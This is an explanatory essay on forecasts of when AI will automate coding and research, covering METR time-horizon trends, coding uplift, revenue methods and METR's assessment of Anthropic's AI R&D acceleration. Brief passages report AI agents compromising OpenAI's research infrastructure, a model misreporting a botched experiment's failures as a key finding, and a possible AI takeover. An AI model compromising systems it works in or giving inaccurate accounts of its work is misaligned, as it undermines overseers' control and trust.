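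One argument for a faster trend is that each doubling of task length may add less difficulty than the one before. Moving from one-hour to one-day tasks might take new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, but a programmer who can handle a six-month project can probably handle a twelve-month one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is a coherent idea, because an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of every length has an infinite 80% horizon by definition.

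*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The argument is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, used to take a small share of computing power, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes a large share, it can't grow much faster than total computing power.

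The AI Futures Project has its own doubts about the method. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that this disagreement alone can produce vastly different forecasts.

### A measure that is running out of tasks

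Time horizons have also become harder to measure. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had earlier reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long a person would need for them instead of timing people.

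Errors in the horizon matter less to a forecast than errors in its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the 2029 date by about five months. A more worrying possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

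Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend that includes the easy stretch will look too steep. But this can't explain the rapid growth of 2026, because GPT-5 was already past that stretch in 2025, with a 50% horizon of over two hours.

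The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's set, AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far bigger gap for real work. The 80% horizons he reports are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI and 41 times shorter inside Google than METR's trend implies for the same models. His comparison uses extrapolated horizons, not measured ones, which may account for part of the gap.

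If the bar for an automated coder were based on easily checked work, a factor of 20 would bring the June 2029 date forward by about 17 months. If it were based on the companies' everyday work, Naam's factors would push the date back by 20 months or more. METR's tasks are closer to easily checked work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score the result. METR's scale also reflects how long a task takes a newcomer, so an employee who knew the project might need much less than eight hours for an eight-hour task.

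METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

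The public models METR tested failed to design a useful evaluation. This weakens the case for AGI soon more than a low coding score would. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and an AI that can't do it needs someone else to choose its questions. However, companies may have better models that they haven't released.

### The AI Futures Model

Time horizons can help predict, at most, when coding will be automated. The AI Futures Project built a three-stage simulation, the AI Futures Model, to model the path from automated coding to superintelligence.

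The first stage is automated coding. In the simulation, AI capability depends on effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks and the remaining human programmers get more done. Forecasters use a measured trend, such as the time horizon, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

Even if coding were instant, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, so the second stage concerns "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland estimates that top human researchers are about four times as good at this as median ones. An AI with better taste than any of them could make faster progress with the same computing power.

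The third stage is a feedback loop. Automated researchers improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute and makes the next generation better at both coding and research. In August 2026 the team added a constraint that a company must train a new model before it benefits from most algorithmic improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

In late 2025 the new simulation put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The evidence of November 2026 called that assumption into question.

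### Coding uplift and revenue

In April the AI Futures Project still relied on the time horizon, and the faster doubling time was a main reason its dates moved earlier. It also saw signs of a change outside the benchmarks, such as the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to some company researchers it respects, who kept predicting automated research even sooner than it did. It argued that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

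By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to prefer extrapolating coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

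The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it vary. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April, staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

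Anthropic's surveys are better evidence of how fast uplift is growing than of its current level. Reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. If staff exaggerate the excess threefold every time, the doubling time stays the same, so the bias would have to grow to create a false trend. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually strong for its release date. Kokotajlo still chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. With 3.5 months, his calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028.

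The team's other new method is based on revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in August was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much the company would earn once it had an automated coder, then works out when its revenue will reach that level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than AI capability, including profit margins and how much computing power the company devotes to customers. Nobody knows how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

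Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three use the same simulation, with the same assumptions about compute and algorithms, and the same person chose the inputs for each. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admits it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

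The three forecasters differed widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. Their August forecasts all assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

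The early dates are within five months of each other, while the late ones span four decades. Lifland allowed more time for undiscovered mistakes in the simulation and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its reliability. A programmer whose AI assistant is brilliant but sometimes misreports what it did must keep checking its work, which limits the productivity gain.

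### Methods and dates in November 2026

The change in November began with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so that a year's progress at the old rate would take about seven months. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

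| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
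| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method for research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further help from automation. It gives September or July, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For the automation levels, the team used a graph from Anthropic showing the share of its research tasks that AI does at each level of human help. This method also leaves out feedback, so its dates will be too late if feedback is strong.

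Each new point on the capabilities index seems to add more uplift than the one before, and the method based on the index extends that trend. If a point used to raise uplift by 2% and now raises it by 5%, future points would raise it by more than 5%, which gives an earlier date than a constant 5% would. The result is December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

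In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop. That is one of the main assumptions sceptics dispute, so the model gives them little reason to change their minds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar date by naive extrapolation, again assuming that the acceleration compounds.

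The team got its earliest date by filtering runs of its own simulation, the AI Futures Model. Each run uses different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. The team kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

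Filtering is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the simulation is roughly right. But fewer than 4% of histories passed the test even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the February date comes from a small and unusual group. In the typical surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's results ten days later, in which no AI-designed evaluation was useful, are hard to reconcile with that. On the other side, Halstead cited preliminary results in August from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, though on tasks with answers that could be checked.

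Drawing on these methods, the team forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The team considers no single method decisive, but says METR's report influenced it most.

The six methods are not fully independent, because almost all of them rely on measurements or staff reports from Anthropic. They could all be wrong together if Anthropic is unusual or if METR overestimated its acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the figure is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2-fold. The team used that level for May, so its schedule would slip by at least six months.

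Others who share the AI Futures Project's general view draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, goes further than the AI Futures Project and, according to Mowshowitz, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

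### How the team's dates moved, and where its model went wrong

Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027* and 2028 by the time he published it. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than an automated coder, was 2030, over a year later than the group's model gave. The new simulation then led both men to move their dates for an automated coder later. In April 2026 they moved those dates about a year and a half earlier, Lifland's to mid-2030, and in August they moved them roughly another six months earlier.

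The change in November was larger than it appears from the dates, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. Kokotajlo's date for the researcher moved by about a year. Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until 2030. If he expected the researcher no earlier than the coder, his date for the researcher moved by more than two years.

Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to correct for unknown errors. He had made his forecast later than the *AI 2027* model implied because the model might be missing something, and by August he was glad he had. He also made his forecast later than the new simulation implied, though by a smaller margin. Three months later, the evidence suggested that the simulation had been too slow.

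Lifland and colleagues considered whether different inputs or changes to the structure of the simulation could explain their error, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. If they are right that recent gains in capability have added more uplift per point, they misjudged how much use researchers could make of better AI, as well as how fast AI would improve. Some of the inputs were also old. Halstead had warned in August that the figures for computing power and staff dated from December, and that rumoured gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might put 2026 above the trend.

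The simulation gave this result a probability of less than 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the result. Someone who trusted the simulation in August could conclude that the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, and the team's dates would then move back towards 2028. The team instead accepted METR's central estimate and changed its forecast to fit.

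## The case for a later date

People who expect AGI in the 2030s or later can accept that AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics in 2026 and that it writes most of the code at Anthropic. They doubt that this puts AI close to doing nearly all cognitive work. Some think that other fields lack the data and quick feedback that made progress in mathematics possible, and some think that benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Others expect growth in computing power to slow down, because it becomes unaffordable or because governments and companies hold it back. All of these views are compatible with thinking that present methods will eventually produce AGI. Doubting the methods themselves is a separate position with different implications for the date.

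### From automated research to general competence

The AI Futures Project treats top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone that faster AI research will bring closer. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They think AI could become superhuman at AI research and still have to wait for data from other fields, so that a superhuman researcher might arrive in 2027 and AGI ten years later. METR's report on Anthropic covers only AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. (Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, but that is a separate dispute.)

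Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Feedback in mathematics is unusually quick. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By contrast, a hospital that changes its treatment for a slow-growing cancer may have to wait five years to learn whether more patients survive.

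Running more copies of an AI only partly solves the problem of waiting for results from long projects. If ten thousand copies each managed a one-year project, their developer would have ten thousand results to learn from, but only at the end of the year. If learning to manage such projects well takes five rounds of trial and correction, each building on the last, it will take five years however many copies take part.

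Most forecasters define AGI as able to do cognitive work, such as planning a clinical trial, but not necessarily physical work, such as giving patients the drug. Even so, an AI may need to see the results of many trials on real patients before it can plan one better than the best experts do.

The best reply is that people learn such jobs from far less data than AI uses. A good surgeon has seen thousands of cases, not millions, and learned much of the rest from books and colleagues. A method of learning from so few examples must exist, and automated researchers could look for it. They could test candidate methods quickly on a computer by giving a model only a small share of the data in some field and checking how well it does. If they found a good method, existing medical records, court files and company archives might be enough to learn from. The disagreement is then about how hard such a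 method is to find, which depends a great deal on automated research.

There is a little evidence on how AI is progressing at work that computers can't check. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is real progress without an automatic score to train against, but it is only one task, and it is part of AI research, which developers care about most. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

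Tadepalli himself calls this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data on automated research may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how such research works. Progress in fields where developers have made no special effort to improve AI would be more informative than another measurement of coding speed.

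### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Rapid gains on benchmarks can make progress elsewhere look faster than it is. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* explains that developers choose tests that seem reasonable for the models of the day. A rise in scores from near zero to near 100% in a year therefore shows that AI has mastered problems that were already almost within its reach, not that it is improving that quickly at everything.

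Naam applies this criticism to time horizons. He converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% horizons that METR's trend would imply. He then compares these with estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google.

| What Naam compares with the internal horizon | Times OpenAI's | Times Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon implied for the same models | 33 | 41 |
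| Horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon implied for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7-hour figure is doubtful because METR's estimate for Mythos in May was just over three hours, so the horizon would have had to double three times in about four months. The figure is also above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements became unreliable. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more believable. They imply horizons of six or seven hours for the companies' models, which matches METR's trend for September if horizons had doubled every four months since May.

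Even these ratios compare different things. METR times people who are new to a project and counts only their successful attempts. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long its research tasks would take a human, according to its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The classifier also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out unclear cases. If the classifier's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, an OpenAI hour represents more work than a METR hour.

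METR's scale is uncertain too. If it had a systematic error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, Naam's ratio for OpenAI could be anywhere from 14 to 76. Counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%, which would widen the gap.

OpenAI's success rates are more useful than the ratios because they show a change over time. They cover research tasks that staff delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI, a task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the next table give these rates. The other two rows come from fitting a curve like METR's to the rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

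| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the gap he describes is real. That horizon also grew slowly, which supports his claim that progress inside OpenAI lags far behind the forecasts. But the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, as agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

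Some of this unreliability may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are impossible or that nobody could work out from the instructions. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Among the tasks that can be done, the implied 80% horizon would have grown from 18 minutes to 36, doubling about every seven months.

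This assumption changes the date by more than a decade. At 19 months per doubling, the horizon would reach Kokotajlo's bar of 2,000 hours in about 2046. If 15% of tasks are impossible, it would do so around the end of 2033. Neither date is a serious forecast, since each rests on four percentages and an extrapolation to much shorter tasks. But Naam's case for a late date depends on slow growth in the 80% horizon, and a modest number of bad requests could explain much of that slow growth.

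The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned to delegate work that suits agents, which would exaggerate the improvement. As agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common.

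Agents' success also varies greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The work that agents can't yet do will limit how much they speed up the whole project.

OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because the definition sets no success rate and allows human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Such an agent can be very useful and still be a long way from an automated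 researcher.

Those who expect AGI sooner can accept all of this and still argue that a constant gap matters much less than a growing one. METR's original paper found that messy tasks were harder for AI than for people, but that AI was improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that still holds, AI's performance on real work will follow its performance on benchmarks after a delay. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months.

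### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tests models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It marks the results against requirements that a human employee would also have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

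In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. A forecaster who relied on the index alone would have missed a large difference in how well the two models do real work.

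A model that meets 82% of the requirements may be less than 82% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager would have had to examine the experiment closely to notice the mistake, and such checking can take up much of the time the AI saved.

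The trial makes AI look somewhat worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Under this rule, models could fail every remaining task even after AI had taken over half of the office's work.

The requirement for a perfect score also helps explain how AI can improve rapidly while having little economic effect. An employer may save little while a model's work still needs correcting, then save a great deal once it doesn't. If many tasks are close to that point, automation could spread quickly after a long period of little apparent change. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, which is consistent with this possibility, but we can't infer from it how long the last 18 points will take.

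### Chips, power and money

AI has improved quickly partly because companies keep spending more on computing power. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Suppose the industry spends $500 billion a year on computing and doubles that every year. After four years it would spend $8 trillion, about 7% of what the world produces today, and after eight years it would spend more than all of it. Electricity is a similar problem. If a company's largest training site draws one gigawatt and that figure doubles every year, the largest site would draw 16 gigawatts after four years, roughly the average electricity use of New York State.

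Better chips and algorithms let developers do more with the same money and electricity, but finding better algorithms also takes computing power. In its September report, OpenAI called computing power a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Automated researchers would make this shortage worse, since they could propose many more experiments than a company could run.

How much a slowdown would delay AGI depends on when it starts. If METR's horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about June 2029. If the doubling time rose to a year at the start of 2029, that date would slip to early 2030; if it rose at the start of 2028, to early 2032. Limits on chips and power would therefore delay AGI only a little if investment holds up until 2029 and a 2,000-hour horizon is enough. They would matter much more if AI has further to go.

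People who expect AGI soon, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, often agree that growth will slow. They think AI may automate research before the limits take effect, after which better algorithms could account for more of the progress. If AI hasn't automated research by then, progress could become much slower and AGI could take decades.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's report on Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) That finding is good evidence that shortages had not yet stopped the acceleration by October 2026, but weaker evidence about 2029, when a further speed-up might require several times as much electricity and money.

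### Deliberate slowdowns

Governments or companies could also delay AGI on purpose, even if the technology advances quickly. Some of the people who most want a slowdown are those who expect AGI soonest. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

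OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 show how difficult it is to slow AI development through caution. On 20 July it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week, but OpenAI offset about 85% of that fall by using more computing power for other models.

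A rule that covers one model may therefore do little more than redirect research. To delay AGI by years, companies or governments would probably have to limit the total computing power used for AI research at every leading company. If only one company stopped, its rivals could continue, and some of its researchers might join them.

A pause would also tend to delay AGI by less than its own length. If companies kept building data centres during a two-year ban on large training runs, they would have much more computing power when the ban ended. Researchers could spend those two years improving algorithms in small experiments, unless the ban covered these too.

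### Doubts about present methods

Some researchers think today's methods will never produce AGI, however much computing power companies add. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, which undermine one common reason for this view, the belief that language models can only recombine what people already know.

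The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised AI agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a couple of months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

Most recent objections are more modest. Tadepalli argues that people have changed their forecasts too quickly, and Naam argues that they rely on the wrong data. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, told MIT Technology Review in November that models' failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and that much more work was needed to understand them. None of these objections depends on present methods failing, and a few years of steady progress on messy work could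 resolve them.

Believing that a basic idea is missing does not by itself justify a late date, because nobody knows when the idea will come. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would be more likely than not to find it within seven years, but there would be a 35% chance that they still lacked it after ten. If automated research raised the annual chance to 30%, they would probably find it within two years. A person who doubts present methods can therefore be confident that AGI is decades away only if they also believe that AI built with those methods will do little to help find better ones.

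## Is AI speeding up its own development, and will the speed-up compound?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR thinks AI is now the main reason. If METR is right, each new model helps Anthropic build the next one sooner, and progress could keep accelerating until AI does the research by itself. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend heavily on this. But a company can also speed up by hiring, running more experiments or adopting a technique that a rival already uses, and those gains don't compound. Most of the debate is therefore about why Anthropic sped up.

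### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such connection reviewed their work.

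The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released and learned when most employees could start using each one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team did not ask to try these models. Mowshowitz notes that including the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that scores from the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared.

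Scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as steeply since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

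When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's early scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is a subjective judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

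Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company did so to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not arrive at 80%.

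Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two estimates agree partly because both rest on Anthropic's data, so they could share an error.

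### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. This is because progress depends on more than researchers' labour.

Cotra treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute is still growing at its old rate, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose computing power and methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If computing power had contributed only half a unit, the total would have to double from 1.5 to 3, and methods would have to improve 2.5 times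 as fast. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks and AI may not have caused all of it. This calculation assumes that a point on the index always represents the same growth in effective compute.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power, because researchers must run experiments to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

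Equal weight is a convenient guess, and the answer is sensitive to it.

| Weight of labour in discovery | Labour needed to discover methods 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 4 times | 5.2 times |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| One third | 8 times | 15.6 times | 27 times |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this and kept progress steady. Anthropic is now using up the easy ideas faster, while Cotra assumes its human workforce is growing at about the old rate. AI must therefore help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. She guesses that, after several months of this, AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher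 or lower.

A tenfold increase in labour here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This speeds up research much more than hiring ten times the staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way and some work has to happen in sequence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". At a fourfold acceleration, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have staff who worked without AI but did four hours of work in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the analysis, considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time. He had expected overall progress in 2026 to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, so METR's report surprised him too.

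Cotra's estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who reported in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls therefore do little to confirm Cotra's estimate, which itself relies on a guess in the last step of the calculation.

If Cotra is right about the present and the speed-up compounds, AI could advance dramatically over the next year. Every step of her argument depends on AI being the main cause of the doubling, which her critics dispute.

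### Experiments, hiring and reasoning training

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. He thinks experiment compute has very probably grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

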